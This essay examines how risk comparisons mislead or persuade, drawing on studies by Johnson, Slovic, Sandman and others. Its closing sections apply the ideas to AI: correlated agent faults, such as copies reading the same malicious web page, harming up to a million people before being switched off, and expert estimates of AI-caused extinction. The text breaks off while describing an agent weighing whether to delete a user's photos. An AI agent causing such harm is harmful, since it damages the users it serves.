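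Risk comparisons can help a regulator decide which risks to reduce first, because the regulator can move money from one danger to another. They are much less help to a manager who wants to justify not buying a filter, because the company will probably keep the money rather than spend it on making roads safer. Even if the regulator decides that other risks should be reduced first, the neighbours have no reason to regard the emissions as acceptable in the meantime.

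Hansson objects even to using comparisons to set priorities if the aim is a single standard for every part of society. Safety at work is connected with labour law, and road safety with town planning, so he doubts that one calculation can decide both. Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, agrees that current methods of calculation are inadequate but acknowledges that they can show where existing resources would reduce more risk. Hansson's objection is a good reason for elected politicians to make the final decision. But if they decide to pay a hundred times as much to prevent a death in one place as in another, they should know it, and a comparison is the easiest way to find out.

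### The National Research Council's position

In its 1989 report, the National Research Council similarly held that comparisons help people understand the size of a risk but cannot show that it is acceptable. Its example was the statement that living near a nuclear power plant for a year is as risky as riding an extra 3 miles in a car. Even if this is accurate, many people will feel that it neglects important differences between the two technologies.

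Like Covello and colleagues, the Council preferred comparisons of the same hazard at different times, or of different ways to achieve the same purpose. When a speaker has to make comparisons with other risks, it recommended using several, partly because people may badly misjudge any single risk, even a familiar one. It also warned that good information doesn't always reduce conflict. Two sides that disagree about who should bear a risk may see their disagreement more clearly once they both understand the numbers.

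In *Purposes of Risk Communication and Risk Messages* (1989), an earlier chapter of the same report, the National Research Council holds that a message has informed people if they understand enough to choose according to their own values. Someone who knows all the dangers of skydiving may therefore choose to jump, and a resident who knows how small the risk from the emissions is may still oppose them. The Council acknowledges that speakers sometimes try to persuade people while claiming only to inform them, and warns that these speakers can lose their audience's trust if people notice.

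The chapter also describes a company, ECOFLO, that did win people over. In 1985 it got permission for a hazardous waste treatment plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, after a final public hearing that lasted 15 minutes. Shortly before, another company had failed to get a waste plant approved there after residents who could not get information organised against it. ECOFLO's vice president, Tom Barbee, had attended meetings of a local task force on hazardous waste since 1979. He asked the fire department what a safe site would need and changed his plans in response. The case was easier than most because the plant would reduce the amount of toxic material in the area. But Barbee also gave residents some influence over the risk itself, which a manager who only compares the risk with driving does not do.

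### Choosing a risk for somebody else

Many risks fall on people who did not choose them. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, another of Hansson's essays, contrasts endangering oneself to earn a fortune with endangering someone else to earn it. Even if the risk is the same size in both cases, it is not necessarily equally acceptable.

A rule against ever endangering people without their consent would be impossible to live by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that anyone who drives through a town slightly increases the chance that each person there will die, so under such a rule any resident could veto any car. It is also hard to find a probability below which consent stops mattering. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that such a threshold fits badly with a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

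Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be endangered by others, but that this right can be overridden. In *Seven Myths of Risk* he says that, barring exceptional cases, it should be overridden only when that is in the interest of the person at risk. The company would have to justify exposing Ms Smith in particular to the emissions, and showing that the risk is small would not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the exposure might be acceptable as part of a fair system of risks and benefits that works to her advantage.

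If this is right, a risk comparison can sometimes contribute to an argument about acceptability. Two neighbours who drive past each other's houses could compare the risks they impose on each other. If one of them drove a lorry and imposed ten times as much risk, the other would have a complaint, and a common unit such as the micromort would help to show it. The manager would need to compare the risk the plant imposes on Ms Smith with the risks she imposes on others, or with what she gains from risks that others bear, rather than with her own chance of dying on the way to the meeting.

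Even someone with nothing to gain can find it hard to choose between risks to other people. Suppose an official must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The first option means 0.9 expected deaths and the second means 1, so an official who only wanted to minimise expected deaths would choose the first. But many people would think it fairer to share the danger, because then nobody would be likely to die.

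### Paying the people who bear the risk

The company could offer each of its 10,000 neighbours $62 a year, the value of 10 micromorts at $6.20 each. This would cost $620,000 a year and leave more than $4 million of the annual benefit, so everyone might seem to gain.

But people put different prices on the same risk. Participants in Howard's classes gave values from $1 to $50 a micromort, which would mean payments of $10 to $500 a year. A payment of $62 would please some neighbours and leave others worse off by their own estimate. If only the person at risk may set the price, as Howard insisted, the company can't use an official figure to set the payment.

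Some jobs pay more because they are riskier, but wages depend on much besides danger, so they don't reliably show what risks people will accept. Otway and Cohen cite guides to setting wages in which danger accounts for at most 10% of a worker's pay. They also found that larger American coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, although the larger mines had fewer accidents.

Offers of money can also insult people. In *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, Covello and colleagues warn that a factory's neighbours may regard a promise of tax revenue as bribery and a warning about lost jobs as blackmail. They advise managers to explain the benefits separately from the risks and let people weigh the two themselves.

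The company could instead wait and pay only those who fall ill. Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of payment relate to whether a risk is justified. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines this question within contractualism, the theory that an action is right if nobody could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Ex ante contractualists judge a risky practice by each person's prospects beforehand, and ex post contractualists judge it by what it does to people. The ex ante view has trouble explaining what victims are owed. If a small risk was in everyone's interest at the start, then on this view the person who later gets cancer seems to have no more complaint than the neighbour who stays healthy.

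Paying victims may also be impossible in practice. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. The chemical causes five of the 105 cases, but no doctor can tell which five. The company could pay all 105 people in full, at twenty-one times the cost of paying only the five, or give each a twenty-first of the proper amount, which would leave the five victims with almost nothing. A payment in advance avoids this problem because it goes to everyone at risk.

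But paying people in advance makes an imposed risk voluntary only if they are free to refuse. If each of the 10,000 neighbours had a veto, one person with a very high price could stop the plant. Without vetoes, the company could endanger people at a price they had not agreed to. The neighbours could vote on the offer, but if it passed, those who had voted against it would still have to breathe the emissions.

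## Whether comparisons backfire

The acceptability claim is a bad argument, but it can still persuade people, or it can enrage them. The manual for plant managers warned that low-ranking comparisons could backfire, which can mean that a comparison angers the audience, makes them trust the speaker less, makes the risk seem larger than it did before, or persuades them of something they have no good reason to believe. These outcomes don't always occur together. One resident may be furious with the manager but leave the meeting with a more accurate idea of the risk, while another may like the manager's comparison and be misled by it.

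### Anger and distrust

According to Johnson, accounts of angry audiences tend to come from large public meetings where a speaker compared unrelated risks, typically with the remark about the drive to the meeting. He treats these accounts as anecdotes. People who go to a public meeting about a factory may be angry before anybody speaks, so their anger afterwards doesn't show how much the comparison added to it.

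A sentence is most likely to offend if it says outright that a risk should be acceptable. Johnson (2004), in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, tested such a sentence in the experiment where he had cut the factory manager's statements down to the comparisons alone. Some of the 303 participants read that the town was in conflict with the manager, and some saw each comparison followed by "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you."

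That sentence didn't lower the ratings, and it increased trust in the speaker. People who never saw it were just as likely to think that the manager was trying to persuade them to accept the risk. They apparently took the comparison itself as a claim that the risk was acceptable, so stating the claim openly may simply have made the manager seem franker. If so, a speaker who doesn't want to make that claim would have to tell people that he isn't making it.

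The sentence may still have done some harm. People who read about a town in conflict and also saw the sentence found the factory's risk less acceptable than people who read about a calm town. This looks like a backfire, since the sentence was meant to make the risk more acceptable, but the contrast doesn't separate the effect of the sentence from the effect of the conflict. Johnson advised his own department that staff who call a risk acceptable should stress that this is the agency's judgement and that individuals may reach a different one.

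A much larger test comes from Japan. After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear power station in March 2011, many experts tried to explain the radiation by comparing it with food standards, natural radiation and smoking. Nearly five years later, Murakami, Nakatani and Oki (2016), in *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides*, tested such comparisons on 9,249 people in Fukushima, Tokyo and Osaka. Everyone read the radiation dose they would get from radioactive caesium in a year's food in their prefecture. The dose was tiny. In Fukushima, it corresponded to an estimated lifetime risk of fatal cancer of 0.064 micromorts. Some people read only the dose, and others read one of twelve versions that added a comparison.

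Murakami and colleagues counted people as showing a "backlash" if they gave the information the lowest of five accuracy ratings. Between 1.5% and 8.6% did so, depending on where they lived and what they read. None of the twelve comparisons significantly changed that share, and none changed how many people thought the information was accurate. This was true even for the comparison with smoking, which would fall in the manual's bottom rank, and among people who dreaded radiation more than average.

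The reader's circumstances mattered far more. The odds of a backlash were about four times as high among people in Fukushima who had evacuated as among people in Osaka. Participants who trusted the central government as a source of information had less than half the odds of everyone else, but only 17% trusted it.

A resident can believe a company's figures and still resent the company for quoting them, so people's views on whether information is accurate don't show whether it angers them. The Japanese study also presented its figures in an online survey, whereas at a public meeting they might come from the firm that ran the plant. It is therefore good evidence that written comparisons from a fairly neutral source don't damage trust, but weak evidence about what happens when a plant manager makes them in front of his neighbours. For that situation, the evidence is still the anecdotes and the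 objections that people raised face to face in Johnson's focus groups.

### How the agency behaves

People can also get angry about a risk when nobody has compared it with anything. For *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), Sandman, Miller and colleagues wrote mock newspaper stories about a state environmental agency dealing with a local danger. They varied how the agency treated residents while trying to keep the risk information the same.

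In their first experiment, 86 people in a New Jersey suburb read about barrels of leaking chemicals and about a planned waste incinerator. In one version of each story, the agency's spokesman shared what he knew and admitted that there was a small risk. In the other, he held facts back and implied that residents were silly to worry. The second version roughly doubled the share of readers who said the barrels would make them angry, from 43% to 85%. But the average rating of how serious the risk was, on a scale from 1 to 6, rose only from 4.18 to 4.59, which could be due to chance. The rating for the incinerator rose even less.

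The second experiment used a much cruder story about the barrels. The rude spokesman refused to name the chemicals because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and the residents were outraged. The polite one handed out a list of the chemicals and a pamphlet about them. This time the 156 participants could not look back at the story while they answered. The seriousness rating was 2.65 for the polite version and 4.96 for the rude one, and the share who said they would be angry was 1% for the polite version and 68% for the rude one.

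The technical information in the two versions wasn't quite identical, although Sandman and colleagues describe it that way. Readers of the rude version learned that the exact composition of the chemicals was still unknown, and it's reasonable to think unidentified chemicals are more dangerous than identified ones. Secrecy also suggests danger, because an agency with good news has less reason to hide it. So some of the difference probably reflects sensible inference as well as anger.

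The third experiment was larger and more realistic, with 595 participants reading about a spill of perchloroethylene, an industrial solvent. The agency either promised to test nearby wells or told residents to make their own arrangements. Sandman and colleagues added each reader's ratings of how worrying, important and serious the risk was into a score out of 18. The average was 13.4 when the agency was helpful and 14.2 when it was not, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The agency's behaviour had no significant effect on whether people would spend $500 to have their water tested.

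These effects are small, but the effect of the risk itself was even smaller. In another version of the story, the spill was about 100,000 times worse, and the score did not change significantly. Part of that factor came from the number of people the spill would reach, which doesn't affect any one reader's danger, but the chemical was also more toxic and the exposures were higher. Several extra paragraphs of technical detail made no difference either. People who read about the unhelpful agency even thought their story had less detail, though it didn't.

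None of these stories contained a risk comparison, so they don't show that comparisons backfire, but they do suggest how one might. If residents hear the remark about their drive to the meeting as contempt, like the rude spokesman's, it could make them angrier and make the emissions seem more dangerous. The experiments also suggest that a good comparison is unlikely to repair the damage after an agency has refused to test anybody's well.

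The results were stronger when people had to rely on memory, as everyone at a meeting does, but the story in those cases was also more extreme. Sandman and colleagues suspect that a real controversy, which may last for months, would make people respond even more to the agency's behaviour and less to the size of the risk. They admit they have no evidence for this.

### When support falls or the risk looks larger

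The clearest experimental sign of a backfire comes from *The Risks of “Putting the Numbers in Context”* (Freudenburg and Rursch, 1994). Participants received information about a hazardous waste incinerator and said how willing they would be to vote for it in a local referendum. A simplified summary of the statistics modestly increased support, while a comparison with the risks of smoking slightly reduced it. The difference between the two messages was statistically significant.

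The comparison with smoking set an imposed risk beside a voluntary one, the kind of comparison the manual warned about most strongly. The result is good evidence that it did worse than plain numbers, but weaker evidence that it did worse than saying nothing, because support fell only slightly. The first finding is enough for a company that has to choose one message to rule out the comparison.

Researchers also can't tell from a vote why someone cast it. Some people may have resented the comparison. Others may have thought about cancer when they read about cigarettes and become more worried about the incinerator, or decided that a risk they would not have chosen needed a better justification. To find out which of these happened, a researcher would have to ask voters separately about their anger, their trust and how large they think the risk is.

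Murakami and colleagues also asked people how large the risk from caesium was, and two of their twelve comparisons made people more likely to call it large. One gave the radiation doses in other prefectures. The other gave an estimate of the cancer risk from caesium alongside the risk from arsenic in rice and *hijiki*, an edible seaweed. The arsenic was equivalent to 0.2 millisieverts of radiation a year, about 200 times the dose from caesium in Tokyo, where people read this version, so it should have made the caesium look trivial. Perhaps some readers mainly learned that their food contained a second poison. But with twelve comparisons and the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would often produce one such result and sometimes two.

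Neither Johnson's experiment on the acceptability claim nor the asbestos jury showed such an increase. So a comparison can occasionally make a small risk seem larger, but there is no good evidence that this is common. Comparisons more often reduce people's concern or barely affect it.

### The asbestos jury and its critic

The asbestos jurors who lowered their ratings had seen the company's table without hearing anybody argue against it. Slovic and colleagues also tested the effect of hearing a counterargument. They recruited 117 people through an advertisement in a community newspaper and divided them into three groups, including the group of thirty who first judged the bare number.

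Before giving any ratings, a second group saw the table and a statement by Dr Davis, a fictitious expert witness for the company. He pointed out that the asbestos risk was a very small fraction of the risk from diet sodas, and said he would have no concern about anyone attending the school, including his own family.

The remaining jurors read all of this and then a reply from Dr Stewart, a fictitious expert for the school.

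| What the jurors read | Jurors | Average rating of the risk (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The number, the table and Dr Davis | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The number, the table, Dr Davis and Dr Stewart | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

Dr Stewart objected that the company's figure relied on an average concentration of asbestos, while the level might be much higher during repair work. He also used familiar arguments against the claim that the risk was acceptable, citing the benefits and the safer alternatives, and pointing out that the pupils, unlike people who smoke or drink diet sodas, had no control over the risk. He conceded that the risk might be very low, but said he would not want to expose his own children even to a theoretical risk if he didn't have to.

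Only the point about repair work concerns the size of the risk, and it's fairly weak. Even if the true figure had been ten times higher, at 2.3 per million, it would still have been the lowest in the table. Yet the jurors' average rating of how high the risk was went all the way back to 3.53. They may have stopped trusting the table altogether, or they may have taken "how high is the risk?" as partly a question about the company, so that an argument about fairness could change their answer.

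The table helped the company when jurors read it without Dr Stewart's testimony. When they read both, the company did about as well as it would have with the bare number alone. No group read his testimony without the table, so the experiment can't show whether he cancelled the table's effect or would have alarmed people anyway.

The groups were also small. Only eight people made up the 30% who found the company guilty after hearing only Dr Davis. Slovic and colleagues report that this share was significantly lower than the 54% in the first group, but a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence for a change in the risk ratings is stronger. Slovic and colleagues asked readers to treat the results with caution because the trial was artificial and the testimony was very short. Real jurors hear days of evidence and then discuss it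 with one another.

Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, repeated the experiment with the same materials and questions. The table again lowered the ratings and the critic again raised them, but both effects were much smaller, and only a minority of judgements changed. His participants had an average age of 52 and initially rated the risk lower than the first jurors had, so their ratings had less room to fall.

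People's general beliefs had more influence than either witness. These included beliefs about whether exposure to a carcinogen means eventual cancer and whether it is acceptable to impose small risks on others. Sex, age, ethnicity, education and income also had more effect than the comparison did.

### Answering objections in advance

Johnson also tested a version in which the company's expert raised the likely criticisms himself and argued that they were wrong, irrelevant or inevitable. The critic then had much less effect, and sometimes none. Psychologists call this inoculation, because people who have already heard a weak form of an argument tend to resist the full version later.

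Raising potential criticisms in advance is useful for a speaker who is right. If a manager tells residents that his emissions estimate is an average and how high the peaks go, he won't look dishonest when an opponent brings up the peaks at the next meeting. Johnson advised his department to mention potential criticisms when it presents a comparison and to refute them "where appropriate and accurate".

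But several of Dr Stewart's objections were correct. An expert who teaches jurors to dismiss the objection that the pupils had no choice makes them worse at judging the case, even if all his numbers are accurate. The honest way to answer a sound objection in advance is to concede it. The company's witness could have said that the table showed only how small the risk was, and that the jurors still had to decide whether the school had any good reason to expose pupils to it.

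In *Varying Risk Comparison Elements* (2004), Johnson used the same imaginary trial but varied what the comparison included. People found less risk and less guilt when a narrative explained and justified the comparison. They were more concerned when it covered injuries and illnesses as well as deaths, but how the deaths were presented made no difference. A company could therefore probably get a more favourable verdict, without using any false figures, by including the narrative and leaving out injuries and illnesses.

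Some of the fall in guilty verdicts after the company's testimony may have been justified. The charge was that the company had exposed people to an "unreasonable" risk, and the size of a risk is relevant to whether it is reasonable. A juror who had thought 0.23 deaths per million was a large risk had good reason to reconsider. But the table didn't show the benefits of the asbestos or whether safer insulation was available. It also mixed different periods of exposure, a fault that even Dr Stewart didn't mention.

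These omissions seem to have mattered. Of the jurors who also heard Dr Stewart's reminder about benefits and consent, 52% found the company guilty, compared with 30% of those who heard only Dr Davis. The reminder should have made little difference if jurors had already thought about benefits and consent, so a good part of the comparison's success probably came from keeping their attention on the size of the risk. That is a failure even though the audience was neither angry nor suspicious, and a speaker who judges by the audience's reaction will not notice it.

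The Japanese study contains a similar warning. Each of the twelve comparisons at least doubled the odds that people said they understood the level of risk. Murakami and colleagues also asked how the risk from caesium compared with the risk of dying in a traffic accident, and the right answer was about a thousandth. Only the comparison that gave the cancer risk from caesium together with the risk from smoking significantly improved people's chances of choosing the right answer. The comparison with smoking alone increased people's sense of understanding the most, but it did not significantly improve their answers.

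Unjustified persuasion has the best experimental support of the four outcomes, although the effects were small when Johnson repeated the jury experiment. It is also the hardest to detect outside an experiment, because people who feel informed don't complain. A speaker can check for it by showing a comparison to a few people, asking what they would decide, and then giving them the best objections. If many change their minds, the comparison persuaded them of more than the size of the risk.

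## Comparisons that mislead through their arithmetic

In the asbestos trial, the company's table compared the risk from three years at a school with the risks from 20 years of smoking and a lifetime of diet drinks. Jurors would have needed a calculator to see what difference the unequal periods made. Such arithmetical mistakes can make a target risk look too small or too large, even when every number is correct.

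### Unequal periods

The table gave 0.23 deaths per million for three years at the school and 11 for eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day. These figures make peanut butter look 48 times as risky, but the table doesn't say how many years of eating it the 11 covers. If we assume 70 years, the annual risk is 0.16 deaths per million for peanut butter and 0.077 for the school, so peanut butter is only about twice as risky. Slovic and colleagues did not make this calculation.

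The company's figure of 11 may instead have been for a single year, which would make peanut butter about 143 times as risky as the school. Seattle Central, an American college, reproduces a textbook table that puts the lifetime risk of the same four tablespoons a day at about 600 per million. Spread over 70 years, that is 8.6 per million a year, which is close to the company's figure.

The table below shows how much riskier each activity is than the school. It counts a lifetime of diet drinks as 70 years.

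| Activity | Period given at the trial | As printed | Per year, if a missing period means 70 years | Per year, if a missing period means one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking a pack a day | 20 years | 380,000 times | 57,000 times | 57,000 times |
| One diet drink a day | A lifetime | 740 times | 32 times | 32 times |
| Four tablespoons of peanut butter a day | None | 48 times | 2 times | 143 times |
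| Living in a brick house | None | 17 times | 0.7 times | 52 times |

On one reading, a year in a brick house is safer than a year at the school, and on the other it is 52 times as risky. Chest X-rays can't be included in the calculation because their risk depends on how many a person has, and the company gave no number. Dividing by years also assumes that every year of exposure adds the same risk. This may be wrong for asbestos, because a child has more time than an adult to develop cancer.

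The asbestos risk is very small on either reading, at 0.23 in a million. The missing periods affect only how much smaller it is than everyday risks, but showing that difference was the table's only purpose.

In general, a target risk looks too small if the reference risk covers a longer period, and too large if it covers a shorter one. Giving both risks over the period that the audience faces avoids this. For a pupil, that means comparing three years at the school with three years of eating peanut butter. The peanut butter risk is either 0.5 or 33 deaths per million, and a speaker who can't find out which is right should choose another reference risk.

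### Averages, peaks and unusual people

In one of the manual's model sentences, a plant manager says that the risk on an average day is a thousandth of the risk on the day a valve failed. Suppose a valve fails on one day a year and by "average day" he means an ordinary day without a failure. If each ordinary day carries one unit of risk, the 364 ordinary days carry 364 units and the day of the failure carries 1,000, which is 73% of the year's risk. A manager who compared the risk from an ordinary day's emissions with the risk of a day's driving would understate the plant's average daily risk by a factor of almost four.

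The opposite mistake is to treat a worst case as typical. An article on Econlib, an economics website, objects to estimates for a "maximally exposed" person who lives within 200 metres of a plant for 70 years and spends all day outdoors. A regulator might sensibly use such an estimate to set a limit that protects everyone, but comparing it with the average American's risk from driving would make the plant look far more dangerous than it is to most of its neighbours. A fair comparison would use average risks for both or worst cases for both.

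An average can also be wrong for the person who hears it. CMA warned its plant managers that speeding home from a party just before dawn is about a hundred times as dangerous as driving to the supermarket. The average risk of driving includes people coming home from parties, so it is higher than the risk to someone who mostly drives to the supermarket. If a speaker tells her that another risk equals the average risk of driving and she thinks of her own trips, she will underestimate that other risk.

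Averaging a risk over people who are never exposed makes it look smaller. In CMA's tables, tornadoes kill 0.4 Americans per million each year, but 2.2 per million in the tornado-prone Midwest. Seattle Central gives the example of bee stings, which kill about 50 Americans a year, or roughly one in 5.5 million. If only one American in 10,000 were stung each year, or 27,500 people, about 1 in 550 of them would die. The true risk for people who are stung must be much lower, since surely far more than 27,500 are stung each year, but it is certainly higher than one in 5.5 million. A speaker should say whom the average covers and, if there are enough deaths to estimate the risk, use a group that resembles the listener.

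### Relative and absolute risk

A relative risk can make a small change sound important. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 57% of patients said they would choose a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% said so when they read it in absolute terms.

Those patients were making an imaginary choice, but Farmer and colleagues (November 2026) tested readers of a real story on the BBC News website in March 2019. The story was about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. In one version, eating more than two portions of mushrooms a week lowered the chance of impairment by 50% compared with eating fewer than one. In the other, about 9 in 100 people who ate more than two portions had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 who ate fewer than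 one.

The website randomly assigned visitors to a version, although people whose browsers didn't allow this saw the absolute version. A link at the end of the story led to a survey, and the analysis covered 1,093 people. Some had to recall the numbers they had read. Others had to convert them, so readers of the relative version estimated the absolute risks.

The 189 people who made these estimates gave median answers of 17 and 9 in 100, close to the true figures of 19 and 9. Individually, though, 97% of them were wrong, and the median error was 11 percentage points for the larger risk and 6 for the smaller. Among the 313 people who read the absolute version and had to recall both risks, the median error was zero.

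Remembering a number is easier than guessing one, so the absolute version was almost bound to do better on this test. The readers' ratings are more informative. People found the two versions equally interesting and, overall, equally easy to understand, so the experiment doesn't support journalists who prefer relative risks because absolute ones seem dull or confusing. Readers of the relative version did rate it as harder to understand if they had first tried to estimate the absolute risks, probably because they had noticed what they didn't know.

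The participants had chosen to take the survey, their average age was 52, and four in five had a degree. They were judging a fairly common condition. Farmer and colleagues warn that even the group's median might be wrong for a rare disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and a risk of 1 in 50,000 would presumably be harder still to guess.

The simplest remedy is to give both absolute risks with the same denominator, as the BBC's second version did. Farmer and colleagues accept that a relative risk may sometimes be appropriate, for instance when people can easily avoid a rare but severe harm by wearing a seat belt.

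### Different harms and simultaneous losses

Two risks may have the same probability but involve very different harms. Someone who confused 200 microCOVIDs with 200 micromorts would mistake a chance of infection for a chance of death. On estimates from December 2020, 200 microCOVIDs gave a 25-year-old only 0.02 micromorts, so the confusion would exaggerate the risk of death ten thousandfold. Comparing only deaths can also understate harm, because a machine that kills one and blinds a hundred of every million workers would look as safe as a 370-mile drive.

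A speaker can avoid both errors by comparing deaths with deaths and injuries with injuries. When no reference risk involves the same harm, they can compare the probabilities alone and say that the harms differ.

An individual's yearly risk also doesn't show whether people die separately or together. In the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figures, which CMA reprinted, tornadoes killed 91 Americans a year and hurricanes killed 93, so an American's yearly chance of dying from each was about 1 in 2.5 million. But the study estimated that a hurricane would kill at least 1,000 people about once every 25 years, and that a tornado was very unlikely to kill that many.

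When most deaths come from rare disasters, the average depends heavily on which years it covers. StatsRef, an online statistics reference, reprints a list of average yearly American deaths that gives 9 for jihadist terrorists, 69 for lawnmowers and 737 for falling out of bed. Some of the averages cover only the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, which even spread over 40 years is about 75 deaths a year, more than lawnmowers cause. The list makes terrorism look less dangerous than it is by leaving out the worst year.

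People may judge risks differently partly because they disagree about how much disasters matter. *Rating the Risks* compared experts' and lay people's risk ratings of 25 activities and technologies with estimated yearly deaths from each. The experts' ratings followed the deaths so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with yearly deaths. Lay people's ratings followed the deaths only moderately, which suggests they were also considering something else.

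The difference is greatest when one event could kill everyone. If each of 8 billion people faces a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, about 8,000 will die. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies together, each person still faces one micromort and the expected number of deaths is still 8,000. But only the second risk could end humanity. A speaker comparing two such risks should give the size and probability of the worst loss as well as the risk to each person.

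### Repetition across many runs

Suppose an AI agent has a harmful fault that occurs on average once in a million runs. Someone who uses the agent a hundred times has a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering the fault, which she might reasonably ignore. The company that operates the agent can't ignore it, because if customers run the agent a million times and the runs are independent, there is a 63% chance that the fault occurs at least once.

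If the fault were fatal, each run would carry a risk of one micromort, the same as driving 370 miles in Britain. That might be a fair comparison for a single user. But the company would be responsible for a million runs, equivalent to 370 million miles of driving, which kills one person on average. Comparing only one run with driving therefore makes the total risk look far too small.

Medical device regulators already consider both levels. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration takes into account how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely it is to harm a patient, and how many patients are exposed to it. If an agent malfunctioned once in 10,000 runs and one malfunction in a hundred harmed someone, a million runs would cause one harm on average.

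The 63% figure is correct only if the runs are independent, and they often aren't. Copies of an agent use the same model, receive the same software updates and may read the same malicious web page. The table below shows three ways a million runs could produce an average of one harmful run.

| How the fault arises | Chance of at least one harmful run | Typical number of harmful runs if there are any |
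|---|---|---|
| Each run has its own one-in-a-million chance | 63% | 1 or 2 |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad update, which makes 1 run in 1,000 harmful | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| A one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that makes every run harmful | 0.0001% | 1 million |

A shared cause like this makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but makes the harm much worse when something does. In the first case, the company could probably compensate the one or two people affected. In the last, the agent might harm a million people before anyone could switch it off.

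The average rate per run is the same in all three cases, so the company can't use it to tell which kind of risk it faces. Testing may not reveal this either, because a million successful runs of the current version would be little evidence about whether the next update will introduce a fault. The company should therefore report the chance per run, the number of runs, and what could make many of them fail together.

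### Measured and judged probabilities

Officials can count road deaths, but AI has never wiped out humanity, so any probability of that event is a judgement. Yet people sometimes compare such estimates with safety figures from aviation or nuclear power.

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes such a comparison by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell reasons that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

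His ratio implies an extinction risk of about 0.1% a year. The article also reports estimates, with no time period, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe: 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. A 10% risk spread over a century would be about 0.1% a year, which matches Russell's ratio. Over ten years it would be about 1% a year, and the ratio would be ten times as large.

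Some estimates come with a time period, but the period can change when others repeat them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes this correctly but later restates it as a chance of extinction by 2030. Spreading a 10% risk over four years instead of ten makes the yearly risk about two and a half times as large.

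The nuclear figure is Russell's example of an acceptable risk, and it isn't a measurement either. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown for every 4,000 reactor-years, a far higher rate than one in ten million. Modern reactors may be much safer, but the record shows that an industry can fall well short of such a standard.

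Aviation has a similar standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), this limit came from expert consensus. Regulators also don't rely on probability alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a rule that an aircraft must be designed to survive the worst single failure, however unlikely.

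These standards are still easier to check than an estimate of AI catastrophe. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) explains that engineers usually start from well-understood ways a system can fail and from measured probabilities, whereas AI systems can behave unexpectedly as their capabilities interact. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that experts on catastrophic AI risk often disagree even about which sequences of events to consider. Estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity run from near 0% to more than 95%, according to HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* ("Will artificial intelligence wipe us out?").

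Comparing AI risk with aviation risk hides a difference in how the estimates are made. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. That number would suggest that engineers had tested the aircraft and calculated the risk, but Axios explains that the same number from an AI researcher can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

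The comparison is still useful because the gap is so large. CMA noted that even slightly inaccurate estimates can be useful when risks differ by factors of 10, 100 or more. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of extinction from AI over the next century at 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of a 10% estimate. That is one in a million a year, still a hundred times Russell's more lenient limit. People who think AI meets the limit would need strong evidence that the risk is very small, and nobody has produced such evidence.

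One objection is that this test is too strict, since anyone could use it to block a new technology by telling a story in which that technology causes extinction. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable, and that the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability.

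In 1942, some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere alight. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions couldn't release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it. They could settle the question because they understood the process well enough to calculate it. Nobody can yet do the same for the risk from AI, so neither a 10% estimate nor a near-zero one has that kind of support.

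Russell's comparison therefore works better as an argument about how much evidence AI companies should have to provide than as a measure of how dangerous AI is. Anyone who uses it should say who made the estimate, what period it covers and how widely other estimates differ. They should also say whether the reference figure is a count of past accidents, a calculation or a limit regulators want industry to meet.

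## Whether an AI system should compare its actions with everyday risks

An AI agent that proposes an action is in much the same position as a surgeon who proposes an operation. It knows or estimates the chance of harm, and a lay person has to decide whether to go ahead. Suppose a woman asks an agent to free space on her laptop. The agent finds 6,000 photographs that look like duplicates and offers to delete them. It estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance that it has matched them wrongly, in which case deleting them would destroy her only copies.

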